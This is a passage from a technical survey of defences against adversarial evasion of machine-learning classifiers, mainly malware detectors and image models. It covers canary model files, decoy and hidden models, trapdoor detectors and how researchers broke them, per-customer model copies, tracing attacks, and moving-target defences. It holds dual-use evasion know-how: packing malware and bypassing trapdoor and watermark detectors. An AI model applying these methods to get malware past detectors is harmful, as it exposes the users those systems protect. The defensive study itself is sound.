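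Criminals do obtain trusted certificates, sometimes by impersonating real companies. Microsoft cites LockerGoga, ransomware that attackers signed with a valid certificate in 2019. That year, Microsoft reported that one of its three monotonic models was protecting an average of 200,000 devices a month from malware that its other models missed.

Monotonic models detect less malware overall because they can't use evidence that a file is harmless. Microsoft therefore runs them alongside ordinary models and combines the scores. The combination may not be monotonic, because added content can still lower the ordinary models' scores. To keep the full guarantee, a provider would have to let a monotonic model block a file on its own and accept the false alarms this causes.

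Attackers can also remove or hide suspicious features by rewriting part of the program, or by packing it to hide its code until it runs. Raff and colleagues consider packing an easier way to evade antivirus products than crafting adversarial examples. Removing a feature is harder than adding one if the malware needs that feature to work, but a monotonic model does nothing to stop an attacker who finds a substitute.

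The guarantee also applies to the features rather than directly to the file. If a model measures what share of a file looks encrypted, an attacker can reduce that share by appending plain text. If it reads only certain positions, as Magika does, an attacker can insert material to push suspicious content out of those positions. Designers have to choose features that additions can't reduce, such as whether a particular function appears anywhere in the file.

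Many tasks have no such features. An attacker who alters a picture replaces pixel values and doesn't add anything. A file sorter like Magika chooses among many types, none of which is more suspicious than the others.

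## Canary models that reveal theft or probing

A provider that can't stop attackers from studying its model may still be able to find out that they have done so. Security engineers plant "canaries" for this purpose, such as a fake password in a place where no honest user would look. If anyone tries the password, the engineers know that someone has broken in. A canary model applies the same idea to machine learning. ("Canary releases" are unrelated. In those, a company gives new software to a few users first, so that any faults affect only them.)

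People use "canary model" and related terms such as "honeypot" for quite different things: planted files, decoy models and traps in a model's own weights.

### A model file that triggers an alert when someone loads it

A 2023 design in NVIDIA's *Defending AI Model Files from Unauthorized Access with Canaries* turns a model file into an alarm:

1. The defender registers with a monitoring service, such as Thinkst Canary, and receives a unique hostname (an internet address written in words).
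2. The defender adds code to a copy of a model so that loading the copy also looks up that hostname. The model otherwise works normally.
3. The defender puts the copy in a private store, where authorised users are unlikely to open it.
4. If an intruder downloads the file and loads it, the intruder's computer looks up the hostname, and the service alerts the defender.

Each file has its own hostname, so the defender can also identify from the alert which store the intruder got into. In NVIDIA's example, the file sits untouched for months until an alert leads the company to a badly configured store.

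The design exploits a weakness in pickle, a common Python format for saving models. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and these can make Python call almost any function, so loading the file runs whatever code its maker put there. Criminals use this to spread malware, and NVIDIA's engineers asked whether defenders could use it too.

A file in safetensors, a safer format, contains a list of the model's arrays, with their sizes and positions, followed by the arrays' numbers. Loading the file copies the numbers into memory and runs no code from it, so the defender can't make it trigger the lookup. NVIDIA prefers safer formats in general and suggests the canary for organisations that still have to support pickle.

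If a thief loads the copy on a computer without a network connection, the lookup never leaves the machine and the defender gets no alert. A thief can also avoid the alarm by extracting the numbers without running the file's instructions. The alarm therefore works best against thieves who don't suspect it. NVIDIA gives no figures for how many thefts these files have revealed.

Canary files are even less useful against offline evasion, because an evader can usually take the model from a product they bought, without entering the company's private storage. The vendor can't put the alarm in the working model, because every honest customer's device would set it off when loading the model. The vendor could hide an unused model in the app as bait, but on most phones the bait would need a different format from the real model, because TensorFlow Lite files don't run Python code when they load. An attacker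 who traces which model the app uses, as Wu and colleagues' tool does, would have no reason to open the bait.

### A visible decoy and a hidden model

A provider can get a warning of offline evasion by pairing a visible local model $V$ with a hidden model $H$ on its server. Every input that $V$ clears goes to $H$ for the final decision. If $H$ blocks the input, an attacker may have tuned it against a private copy of $V$.

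Models also disagree about malware that nobody has tuned to evade them. In the Defender example, three models scored a file close to zero and a fourth scored it 0.99. The file came from a small attack that mostly hit businesses in Canada, and Parikh and colleagues don't suggest that the attackers had tuned it against the three models.

The value of an alarm depends on how common each kind of disagreement is. Suppose attackers have tuned 1% of malicious inputs against $V$. Of these, 60% pass $V$ but fail $H$, and 2% of ordinary malicious inputs do the same. Among 10,000 malicious inputs, the 100 tuned ones cause 60 alarms and the other 9,900 cause 198. The probability that an alarm comes from a tuned input is

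$$P(\text{tuned}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{0.01\times 0.60}{0.01\times 0.60+0.99\times 0.02}=\frac{60}{258}\approx 23\%.$$

The alarm raises the probability of tuning from 1% to 23%, but more than three quarters of alarms still come from ordinary malware.

This calculation leaves out harmless inputs, which $H$ sometimes blocks by mistake. Suppose one input in 1,000 is malicious, $V$ clears nearly all the harmless inputs, and $H$ wrongly blocks one in 1,000 of those. In a million inputs, malicious ones then cause about 26 alarms and harmless ones about 999. Only six of these 1,025 alarms come from tuned inputs.

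The provider therefore needs a hidden model that almost never blocks harmless files, or analysts who confirm that a file is malicious before anyone counts the alarm. Parikh and colleagues give an example of a Defender model with a false positive rate of 0.0001% when it blocks only files that score above 0.90. That rate would produce about one false alarm per million harmless files, but such a strict threshold may let more malware through.

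### What repeated alarms add

Several alarms from one source, such as a sender or customer account, can be stronger evidence of tuning than a single alarm. Suppose 1% of the sources that send malicious inputs tune all of them and the other 99% tune none. The odds that a source tunes its inputs are 1 to 99. A tuned input is 30 times as likely as an untuned one to cause an alarm (60% against 2%), so one alarm raises the odds to 30 to 99, or about 23%. If alarms were independent, a second would multiply the odds by 30 again, to 900 to 99, or about 90%.

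Alarms from one source are rarely independent, because criminals often send many versions of the same malware. If $V$ misses one version by accident, it will probably miss similar ones too. *Making Machine Learning Systems Robust for Security*, from the security company Trend Micro, gives some evidence of this. Random changes to a malicious file produced an undetected version about 7% of the time. Further changes to a version that had already evaded detection did so about half the time.

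Suppose that after one alarm, an ordinary source has a 50% chance of causing another with its next file, and a source that tunes its files has an 80% chance. Each further alarm then raises the odds that the source is tuning its files by a factor of only 1.6.

| Alarms in a row from one source | Probability of tuning if alarms are independent | Probability of tuning if alarms tend to repeat |
|---|---|---|
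| 1 | 23% | 23% |
| 2 | 90% | 33% |
| 3 | 99.6% | 44% |

The provider also has to count the inputs that cause no alarm. A mail server that forwards 100 ordinary malicious files would cause two alarms on average at the 2% rate, so two alarms from that server are weak evidence of an attack. An attacker can weaken the evidence further by sending each file from a different account.

### Tuned inputs that cause no alarm

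In this example, 40% of tuned inputs cause no alarm. Some of them fail against $V$, and the rest fool both models and reach victims. Fewer alarms could mean that attackers have given up or that they have become better at fooling $H$.

The number of tuned inputs that fool both models depends on how much $H$ differs from $V$. If they differed only in their random start, roughly 65% of the inputs that fooled the decoy would probably cause an alarm, based on the 35% success rate in the Gmail tests. An attacker who prepared inputs on many surrogates would cause far fewer alarms.

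A provider can make $H$ differ more from $V$ by giving it different features and training data, but the two models will then disagree more often about ordinary malware. Suppose a new $H$ catches 80% of the tuned inputs that pass $V$, but disagrees with $V$ on 5% of ordinary malicious inputs. The probability that an alarm comes from a tuned input then falls from 23% to 14%. The provider should probably accept this, because stopping more attacks matters more than making alarms a more reliable sign of tuning.

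A decoy also gives attackers something to practise on. Trend Micro advises security companies to limit the distribution of free tools that contain a local model, because attackers can use them to test malware unobserved. Its researchers needed about 60 attempts to produce each working, undetected file when they could see the model's score, and about 500 when they could see only its verdict. Both numbers are small for a program running on a private computer. A company that must ship a local model anyway loses little by also using it as a decoy, but shipping one only as bait gives attackers a surrogate, and everything they learn from it may help them against $H$.

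### Where the idea comes from and whether anyone uses it

*Using honeypots in a decentralized framework to defend against adversarial machine-learning attacks* (Younis, 2018), a master's thesis, may be the first clear proposal for a decoy model. It describes a network of honeypots that protects an online machine-learning service. Bait leads attackers towards a decoy, so that they learn the wrong labels and waste computing time. Younis mainly wanted to mislead attackers, which doesn't require comparing a visible and a hidden model's verdicts on each input.

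In *Luring of transferable adversarial perturbations in the black-box paradigm*, Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2020) tested a way to make attacks on a visible model fail against a hidden one. They added a removable network to the target model and trained it to lead attackers towards input changes that don't fool the target on its own. In experiments on three datasets of small images, this blocked strong attacks even when the attacker could make large changes. Such a decoy could produce more useful alarms, because more of the inputs that fool it would fail against the hidden model.

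Feldsar (2023) used several surrogate models together to detect adversarial inputs and tested them against seven white-box attacks and an attacker who adapted to the defence. This resembles the decoy idea because it also uses additional models to judge whether someone has tuned an input.

In 2021, Apple planned to use a visible and a hidden check to find known images of child sexual abuse among photos that people upload to iCloud. The phone would compute a perceptual hash of each photo, a code that stays much the same after small edits, and compare it with an encrypted list. Someone could alter harmless pictures so that they falsely matched the list. According to a passage from Apple that the blog Educated Guesswork quotes, a second, independent hash on Apple's servers would reject such pictures before an employee reviewed them. The second hash would check only photos that had already matched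 on the phone, so it wouldn't catch an image that someone had altered to avoid a match.

Microsoft Defender, which uses both local and server models, is the closest product in wide use. Parikh and colleagues recommend monitoring deployed models for signs of tampering, but they don't suggest treating disagreement between local and server models as an alarm. No provider appears to have published results from using a decoy to detect offline evasion, so the idea is only advice, and the 60% and 2% in the calculation are assumptions.

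### Traps inside the model

A defender can also build the canary into the model that makes the decision. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019), in *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, planted weaknesses called trapdoors in image classifiers. An attacker who searches for a small change that fools the model should find a trapdoor before a natural weakness, and the defender can recognise the resulting input.

To protect one label, such as "stop sign", the defender chooses a faint pattern and adds it to some training pictures of other things. If $x_i$ is a pixel value and $\delta_i$ is the pattern's value at that pixel, the new value is

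$$x'_i=(1-m_i)\,x_i+m_i\,\delta_i.$$

The number $m_i$ is 0.1 inside the pattern and 0 elsewhere, so a pixel of 100 under a pattern value of 250 becomes 115. The defender labels all these pictures "stop sign" and trains the model on them together with ordinary pictures. The model learns that the pattern means "stop sign", whatever else is in the picture.

Inside the model, pictures with the pattern produce similar values in the layer just before the output. The defender records the average of these values as the trapdoor's signature $S$. If $g(x)$ stands for the values that a new picture $x$ produces, the detector flags the picture when

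$$\frac{g(x)\cdot S}{\lVert g(x)\rVert\,\lVert S\rVert}>\tau.$$

The left side is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of values, and $\tau$ is a threshold the defender chooses. An attacker who wants the model to classify a picture as a stop sign follows the gradient towards that label. The trapdoor makes that label easier to reach, so the picture usually ends up with values close to $S$, even if it doesn't contain the exact pattern.

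Shan and colleagues tested trapdoors on digits, traffic signs, small photos of objects, and faces of 1,283 people. When every label had a trapdoor, the detector caught at least 94% of the pictures made with each of six standard attacks and wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary pictures. The trapdoors lowered the models' accuracy on ordinary pictures by at most about one percentage point.

The researchers also trained a surrogate on the answers of a traffic-sign model with one trapdoor. The surrogate learned the trapdoor, and the detector caught over 95% of the pictures prepared on it. When attackers instead prepared pictures on the original model from before the trapdoor training, at most 3% made the protected model give the wrong label they wanted. These results are promising against offline evasion, because the defender could recognise an input prepared in private when it arrives.

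But a false alarm rate of 5% is too high for most services. If one picture in 1,000 is adversarial, fewer than 2% of the flagged pictures will be adversarial. The researchers also assumed that attackers have the model but not the detector. A phone app that runs the detector locally gives attackers both. To keep the detector secret, the provider has to run it on a server, and the app has to send each picture or the model's internal values there.

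### How researchers broke the trapdoors

In *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, Carlini (2020) defeated the basic version within two and a half hours of first seeing the code. He changed a picture until the model misclassified it, then changed it further to make it less like the signature. Whenever the model stopped misclassifying the picture, he went back to the first step. The changes stayed within the size limit that Shan and colleagues had set. At a threshold that flagged 10% of ordinary pictures, the detector caught none of the adversarial ones.

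Keeping the signature secret didn't help either. Carlini could estimate it by making ordinary adversarial examples, which the trapdoor attracted, and averaging the internal values they produced in the model. This works because the defence makes adversarial examples resemble the signature. A trapdoor that attracts attacks more effectively therefore also makes its signature easier to find and avoid.

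Carlini shared the attacks with Shan and colleagues, who tried two repairs before their paper appeared. They made the detector compare only a random 5% of the internal values, and they planted several trapdoors for each label. On handwritten digits, an attacker who knew the signature succeeded almost 90% of the time without the random selection and about 40% with it. With both repairs, an attacker who had to estimate the signature succeeded less than 40% of the time. The researchers had little time for these tests and expected that attackers could improve their estimates.

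In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) then attacked a version that compared random selections of the internal values. They refined Carlini's method so that progress towards either goal, producing the wrong label or evading detection, undid less of the progress towards the other. With the detector set to flag 5% of ordinary pictures, all their attacks on small colour photos produced the chosen wrong label undetected. Shan and colleagues had reported that 2% of attacks succeeded at that setting. Even when the detector flagged half the ordinary pictures, 92% to 93% of the new attacks succeeded. Shan and colleagues confirmed that the pictures evaded their detector.

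Bryniarski and colleagues gave the attacker full access to the detector, which a real attacker would have if the detector ran on their phone. For a detector hidden on a server, the best evidence is still the hurried test on digits, in which up to 40% of attacks succeeded. That would be a useful reduction, but much weaker protection than one would expect from the original 94% detection rate.

### HoneyModels

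*HoneyModels* (Abdou, Sheatsley and colleagues, 2022) planted a watermark instead of a pattern for each label. A secret key determines which of a picture's pixels to change and how. The researchers changed those pixels in part of the training data and gave the changed pictures wrong labels. An attacker who follows the model's gradients should then reproduce some of the watermark. The detector checks the selected pixels of each new picture for the watermark, so it doesn't need the model's internal values.

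The HoneyModels detector had an overall accuracy of 69.5%, which counts both the adversarial pictures it caught and the ordinary ones it correctly left alone. The paper's abstract presents this figure as the share of adversaries revealed. On handwritten digits, the detector caught 54.0% of adversarial pictures and flagged 14.1% of ordinary ones. On small colour photos, the figures were 50.5% and 37.8%, not much better than flagging pictures at random.

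Detection rates varied greatly between attacks and between types of picture. On digits, the detector caught every picture from an attack that changes all the pixels slightly, with a false alarm rate of 4.9%. On colour photos, it caught 40.2% of the pictures from the same attack. The researchers ran this attack for only five steps per picture, whereas Zhou and colleagues used up to 400 steps against phone models.

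Abdou and colleagues also checked whether attackers could tell that a model contained a watermark. They compared groups of 50 adversarial pictures made on watermarked and ordinary models, and in most cases a statistical test couldn't reliably separate them. But they didn't test an attack designed to find or avoid the watermark. Every picture carries traces of the same secret changes, so averaging the changes over many pictures might reveal the watermark, as Carlini's averaging revealed the trapdoor's signature.

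### Can a trap stay hidden and still catch attackers?

*Graph Neural Backdoor* (2024), a survey of planted weaknesses in models that analyse networks of connected data, warns that attackers may check for a honeypot before they attack. It lists countermeasures against such checks as an area for improvement. A honeypot has to be easy for an attacker's search to find but hard for the attacker to recognise.

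*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, July 2026) proves that, for a large class of networks, someone who trains a model can plant a backdoor that is statistically undetectable even to people who have all the weights. The backdoor lets its owner find very different inputs to which the model gives unusually similar outputs. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the backdoor can find such inputs in a feasible time.

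That makes this kind of backdoor useless as a trap, because an attacker's search will never find it. The proof doesn't rule out a trap that attackers find easily but can't recognise. But such a trap has to influence the attacker's results, and Carlini used averaging to locate the trapdoor from that influence.

Later accounts of trapdoors can be too favourable. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes the defence as detecting adversarial examples accurately with little effect on normal use. This matches Shan and colleagues' results against attackers who didn't know about the trapdoors, but not the results of Carlini or of Bryniarski and colleagues.

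### What each device can detect

| Device | What causes an alarm | Earliest possible alarm | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary file | Someone loads the planted file on a connected computer | Soon after the theft | Files opened offline, and models taken from a product |
| Decoy with a hidden model | The hidden model blocks an input that the decoy cleared | When a tuned input reaches the hidden model | Inputs that fool both models |
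| Trap inside the model | An input resembles the trap's signature or contains its watermark | When a tuned input reaches the detector | Inputs tuned to avoid the trap |

None of these devices detects trials that an attacker runs privately. A provider can monitor trials only if the attacker sends them to the provider's server, and it can identify whose copy the attacker used only if it gave recipients different copies.

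The timing of an alert affects what a defender can do. A canary file may trigger an alert before the thief has prepared any inputs, which gives the company time to close the breach and replace the stolen model. A decoy or a trap gives no alert until the attacker sends a tuned input, and a criminal may send that input to thousands of people at once. If the hidden model blocks the input, those people are safe and the provider has a sample of the attack to learn from.

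## Giving customers different copies and tracing attacks to a copy

An attacker who tests attacks on a private copy of a model can trust the results because every other customer has the same model. *Defeating Machine Learning*, a 2015 talk by Klein and Peters at the Black Hat security conference, demonstrated this with a malware detector that the attacker owned but couldn't take apart.

Klein and Peters proposed giving each customer a different detector. They trained a base model on 20,000 harmless and 20,000 malicious files, then trained ten versions of it, each with 1,000 more harmless files that the base model had wrongly flagged. In a real product, those files would come from the customer's own computers. On average, the versions missed 3.2% of malicious files and wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless ones, compared with 3.3% and 2.1% for the base model. But any two versions shared only about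 46% of their mistakes.

An input that evades one version should therefore evade only some of the others. The 46% is a rough guide because it measures overlap in ordinary mistakes, not in inputs tuned by an attacker. The slides also don't define the overlap. If it means the shared mistakes divided by all mistakes made by either version, a file that fooled one version would have fooled another about 63% of the time.

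### How far an attack reaches

Let $r_j$ be the chance that an input tuned on the attacker's copy also fools customer $j$'s copy. If there are $N$ other customers, the attack can be expected to reach this share of them:

$$R=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} r_j.$$

If all the copies are identical, $R$ is 1. If every $r_j$ is 5%, an attack on 1,000 customers reaches about 50.

A vendor that makes only a few versions gets less protection, because some customers have the same version as the attacker. If the vendor hands out $m$ versions at random, and an input tuned on one version fools each of the others with probability $r$, then

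$$R=\frac{1}{m}+\left(1-\frac{1}{m}\right)r.$$

With six versions and $r$ at 5%, the attack still reaches about 21% of customers. Researchers have trained six models together so that attacks on one would fail on the others. But Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers* that the computation needed for such training grows with the square of the number of models.

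These formulas describe a single input. A criminal who sends one victim 14 different files, each with an independent 5% chance of success, has about an even chance that at least one will work.

### Making many copies from one model

Zhang and colleagues found a way to make a unique copy for every buyer without training the model again:

1. The seller trains one base model $M$.
2. For each buyer $i$, the seller picks a secret random number and uses it to generate patterns for every label the model can give.
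3. The seller builds a small component $R_i$ that scores a picture by how well it matches each label's patterns.
4. The buyer's copy adds these scores to the base model's scores and rescales the total:

$$M_i(x)=\frac{M(x)+R_i(x)}{\lVert M(x)+R_i(x)\rVert_1}.$$

The planted component steers the attacker's search toward changes that work only on that copy. Suppose a picture has two pixels, and the pattern for the wrong label is $(1,-1)$ in the attacker's copy and $(1,1)$ in the victim's. The attacker finds that raising the first pixel by 3 and lowering the second by 3 increases the planted score by 6. In the victim's copy, the two changes cancel out and the planted score stays the same. The pictures in the experiments had 3,072 numbers each, and random patterns of that length are nearly always close to right angles to each other, as these two are.

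With only one pattern per label, the planted component had little effect for some pictures. The researchers' best design uses several patterns per label and raises the score whenever a picture's match with a pattern is near one of many evenly spaced values, which a small change to almost any picture can achieve. The gradients of two copies with this design were nearly at right angles for most pictures, which is when attacks transfer worst.

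Another design adds part of each label's score to that of a randomly chosen partner label, with different partners in each copy. It has no planted patterns and adds almost no overhead, but it can't protect a detector that outputs only "malicious" or "harmless". Such a detector has just two possible pairings, and both give the same verdicts. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding dummy labels to models with few real ones.

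The experiments tested the designs on small photos of objects and on traffic signs, with three attacks that use only the model's final label. The table shows how often an input that fooled the attacker's copy also fooled another copy. Each range covers the three attacks.

| How the copies differ | Photos of objects | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| Trained again from a different random start | 5.5–27.0% | 5.4–7.8% |
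| Different partner labels | 20.5–34.0% | 7.9–19.8% |
| One planted pattern per label | 39.1–47.7% | 13.5–28.4% |
| Several planted patterns per label | 2.5–9.2% | 0.5–8.4% |
| Several planted patterns and a different random start | 2.5–5.3% | 0.1–2.3% |

The best planted patterns did better than retraining in five of the six combinations of attack and dataset. These patterns lowered accuracy from 96.3% to 94.5% on the photos and from 95.8% to 95.3% on the signs. Training each copy separately took 3,800 seconds and 78 MB of storage per copy. The planted patterns needed no training and took 2 KB per copy, but they added 0.4 milliseconds to an inference time of 3.5 milliseconds.

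The main weakness is that Zhang and colleagues assume the model runs on a server or in protected hardware, where buyers can't read their copy's weights. In an ordinary phone app, the base model and the planted component are separate pieces of a program that the attacker can read. The attacker could remove the component and tune attack inputs on the base model, which every copy shares. Varied copies therefore don't replace the protections that hide a model's weights.

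### Tracing an attack to a copy

If copies differ, an input tuned on one of them may also show which one it was. Fang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Tracing the Origin of Adversarial Attack for Forensic Investigation and Deterrence*, gave each copy a small additional network called a tracer. If $C$ is the main classifier, which is the same in every copy, and $T_i$ is buyer $i$'s tracer, the copy computes

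$$M_i(x)=C(x)+\alpha\,T_i(x).$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the tracer's influence, and the researchers tried values from 0.05 to 0.15. They trained the tracer so that tiny changes to a picture alter its scores a great deal. Each buyer's copy has the same tracer but assigns its scores to the labels in a different order. Because the tracer's scores are easier to change than the main classifier's, an attacker's search mostly changes the tracer's scores.

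To trace an evading picture, the investigator runs it through every copy. In each copy, the label with the highest score, $a$, is probably the one the attacker wanted, and the label with the second-highest score, $c$, is probably the correct one. The investigator picks the copy whose tracer favours $a$ over $c$ most strongly:

$$s=\arg\max_i\bigl(T_i(x)[a]-T_i(x)[c]\bigr).$$

For example, suppose $\alpha$ is 0.15 and the main classifier scores an altered picture of a truck 0.52 for "truck" and 0.40 for "ship". In the attacker's copy, the tracer's scores are −0.5 for "truck" and 0.9 for "ship". The totals are 0.445 and 0.535, so this copy outputs "ship", and the tracer's difference is 1.4. In another copy, the tracer's scores are 0.2 for "truck" and 0.1 for "ship", so that copy outputs "truck" and its tracer's difference is 0.1. The investigator picks the attacker's copy because its tracer's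 difference is larger.

Fang and colleagues tested this with five copies, six combinations of network and dataset, and four attacks, using 1,000 evading pictures each time. At the highest $\alpha$, the method identified the right copy for 90.2% to 98.0% of pictures, compared with 20% for guessing. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by less than one percentage point. At the lowest $\alpha$, the identification rate fell to 70% in the worst case.

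These rates include many pictures that fooled only the attacker's own copy. Such pictures are easy to trace, since an investigator can see which copy they fool, but they would not have harmed other customers. For two of the attacks on one classifier, the researchers reported separate figures for pictures that also fooled other copies. At the highest $\alpha$, the method correctly traced 81 of 108 such pictures from one attack (75%) and 322 of 342 from the other (94%).

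Tracing also gets harder as the number of copies grows. With ten copies of the same classifier, the method identified the right one more than 96% of the time, but a product may have thousands of customers. If each comparison with an innocent customer's copy had an independent 0.45% chance of going wrong, tracing would succeed 96% of the time among ten copies, 64% among 100 and about 1% among 1,000. Real accuracy would probably fall more slowly, because when a picture strongly affects the attacker's tracer, nearly all of its comparisons will come out right. Even so, results from ten copies may not apply to a mass-market app.

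Cheng, Min and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of the Adversary from a Single Adversarial Example*, proposed another way to trace an attack from one input. They put a watermark based on a random mask into each copy, so that adversarial examples made on different copies differ. One version of their method compares the adversarial example with the original input, and the other needs only the adversarial example. The second version suits offline evasion better, because a defender who catches an adversarial example rarely has the original input.

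Investigators can sometimes identify an attacked model even if nobody prepared it for tracing. In *Unraveling Adversarial Examples against Speaker Identification*, Joshi, Thebaud and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to identify which of four voice-recognition models an attacker had used, and it was right 72.28% of the time. This is lower than the rate with planted tracers, which suggests that the tracers help, although the tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

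A vendor that acts on a trace could accuse an innocent customer. Fang and colleagues' method always picks one of the copies, even if the attacker tuned the input on a surrogate or another company's product. The vendor would need a minimum difference below which it accuses nobody, or several inputs from the same attack that point to the same copy. Even a correct trace identifies only the copy, which a criminal may have bought under a false name or taken from an honest customer's computer. The vendor can still close the account linked to that copy and review its other activity.

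### Replacing a model after a leak

*Post-breach Recovery* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2022) describes Neo, a system for companies whose models run on servers that someone might break into. The owner trains several versions of the model, adding different artificially generated data to the training set each time, so that the versions have slightly different boundaries between labels. Once the owner knows that a version has leaked, it replaces that version with another and checks each new input against the leaked one to find inputs tuned on it.

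The check works because an attacker tunes an input to fit the leaked version, and the input usually fits that version better than its replacement. Let $\ell$ be the loss, a measure of how badly a model's scores fit a label $y$. In outline, the filter rejects an input if

$$\ell(F_{\text{new}}(x),y)-\ell(F_{\text{old}}(x),y)>\tau,$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold. With a common loss, $-\ln p$, an input that the old version assigns to the wrong label with 99.9% confidence has a loss of 0.001. If the new version is only 60% confident in that label, the loss is 0.51. The two versions usually agree much more closely about an ordinary picture.

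Shan and colleagues measured how many times a model could leak before inputs tuned on all the leaked versions fooled the next version and got past its filters. Neo survived seven to ten leaks on tasks that included recognising faces, objects and cancer. The attacker had full access to every leaked version and its filters, and to 10% of the original training data. Seven attacks designed to get around Neo typically reduced the number of leaks it survived by less than one. Existing methods for training sets of models so that attacks on one fail on the others survived less than one leak on average.

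Neo suits server-side models much better than models that ship in products. It assumes the attacker has the old versions but can only query the current one. A customer who receives every update also has the current version, so each update is effectively leaked on the day it is released. Even if the vendor kept the current version secret, monthly releases of the older ones would use up ten leaks in less than a year.

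A vendor could still apply the idea to a hidden model on its server by treating the shipped local model as the leaked version. The server would then filter out inputs that fit the local model suspiciously well. Such a fit is more specific evidence of tuning than the disagreement between models that a decoy model relies on. But the server has to run every leaked version, as well as the current model, on every input, so after seven leaks each query would go through eight models.

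### Attackers who pool several copies

An attacker who buys the product under several names can compare the copies. The simplest approach is to average their outputs. Ignoring the rescaling, the average of $n$ copies is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(M(x)+R_i(x)\bigr)=M(x)+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}R_i(x).$$

When an attacker averages several copies, the base model stays the same and the planted components partly cancel out. If the components are random and independent, their average typically shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of copies, so with 16 copies it is about a quarter as strong as a single component. The attacker's search then mostly follows the base model, and the attack it finds is more likely to work on every customer's copy.

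Zhang and colleagues tested an attack of this kind, assuming that the attacker had recovered all the weights. The attacker tuned pictures on the average of the copies in a pool and kept only those that fooled every copy. The protection weakened steadily as the pool grew, though varied copies still protected better than identical or merely retrained ones.

Zhang, Fang and Chang (2023), in *Adaptive Attractors*, found that the success rate of attacks on the earlier planted features rose in direct proportion to the number of copies the attacker pooled. Their new design adjusts how strongly the planted features affect the output, and it kept the success rate at around 15% even when attackers pooled many copies.

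Tracing gets worse even faster when an attacker pools copies. When an attacker tuned pictures to fool two of Fang and colleagues' copies at once, the identification rate fell from 98% to 50%. The researchers brought it back to 97.5% by training a different main classifier for each of six copies, with gradients that point in different directions. But the vendor then has to train a new classifier for every customer, which loses the main advantage of adding a tracer to a shared classifier.

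Pooling copies is easiest with free apps, which anyone can install many times. The app's maker can make pooling more expensive by tying each copy to an account or a device, but criminals can buy accounts and second-hand phones.

### Detectors that change over time

A vendor can also vary the model over time, by switching among several models or regularly generating new ones. An attacker whose file passes in testing then can't be sure that the same model will classify it later. *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection* (Rashid and Such, 2023) tested four such defences on Android and Windows malware.

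The attacker trained several kinds of surrogate model on each defence's outputs and used only altered files that fooled at least three-quarters of the surrogates. On the Android data, more than 65% of these files evaded most of the defences, compared with about 50% for earlier attacks. On the Windows data, where the attacker could add features but not remove them, the evasion rate reached just over 40%, compared with about 10% for earlier attacks.

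Rashid and Such summarise the improvement as more than 50%, but don't say whether they mean percentage points or a relative increase. Neither reading fits these results well, because the evasion rates rose by about 15 and 30 percentage points, or about 30% and 300% in relative terms.

Attackers who queried the defences directly did even better. With up to 500 queries per file, they evaded the tested defences 69% to 90% of the time on average, depending on the dataset. Those averages include three defences that never change. As in their work on query detection, Rashid and Such altered lists of features rather than building working programs.

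Two of the four defences meant to vary the model hardly did so in practice. One was supposed to choose among several models but always chose the same one, and the other made new models only when it was idle. A third, Morphence, replaced its models after a set number of queries. The researchers could estimate that number by sending the same file thousands of times until the verdict changed, and an attacker who knew it could finish before the models were replaced. StratDef, which switches among different kinds of model, resisted surrogate attacks better. On the Windows data, a file that had evaded StratDef once evaded it again in only about half of repeated attempts, whereas files that evaded the other defences did so every time.

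Even StratDef would offer less protection against offline evasion if every customer received the same set of models, because an attacker could scan each file 100 times on a private copy and send only the files that pass every time. Rashid and Such recommend combining different kinds of models, checking that the defence changes, and making it change by time or chance instead of in response to queries. They also suggest adding a stateful defence, which would help only where the vendor can see the queries.

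### The work of maintaining many versions

Klein and Peters listed logistics, cost and perceived risk as the reasons security vendors hadn't varied their models. Their results show one of the risks. The ten retrained detectors were similar on average, but the best wrongly flagged 1.6% of harmless files and the worst 3.5%, so a customer with the worst would get more than twice as many false alarms as a customer with the best. A vendor with thousands of versions can't examine each one closely before release.

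Support also becomes harder, because two customers may get different verdicts on the same file and the vendor has to recreate the right version of the model to find out why. Urgent fixes are harder too, because a vendor that retrains at each customer's site would have to repeat the correction at every site and check that it worked, whereas Cylance had one model to correct in 2019.

Planted patterns reduce this work because the vendor can correct the base model once and add the existing patterns again, at 2 KB per customer. But the vendor still has to deliver a different model to each customer, so the app may have to download the model after installation instead of including it in the package that everyone gets from an app store.

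### Watermarks for stolen models

Watermarking a model resembles tracing, but it is used to detect a stolen model rather than to find which copy an attack came from. *THEMIS* describes a tool that app stores could use to mark models in apps that developers submit. The tool extracts a model, changes some of its weights so that secret trigger inputs produce chosen answers, and puts the model back in the app. If the model later turns up in another app, the store can send it the trigger inputs and check for those answers, even if the thief has encrypted the model. The tool marked models in 327 of 403 real apps (81%).

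The watermark doesn't stop or reveal evasion. The store checks for it by querying a suspicious app, but an evader keeps the stolen copy private and sends out only altered files or pictures. Those inputs wouldn't identify the copy anyway, because everyone who downloads the app gets the same watermark.
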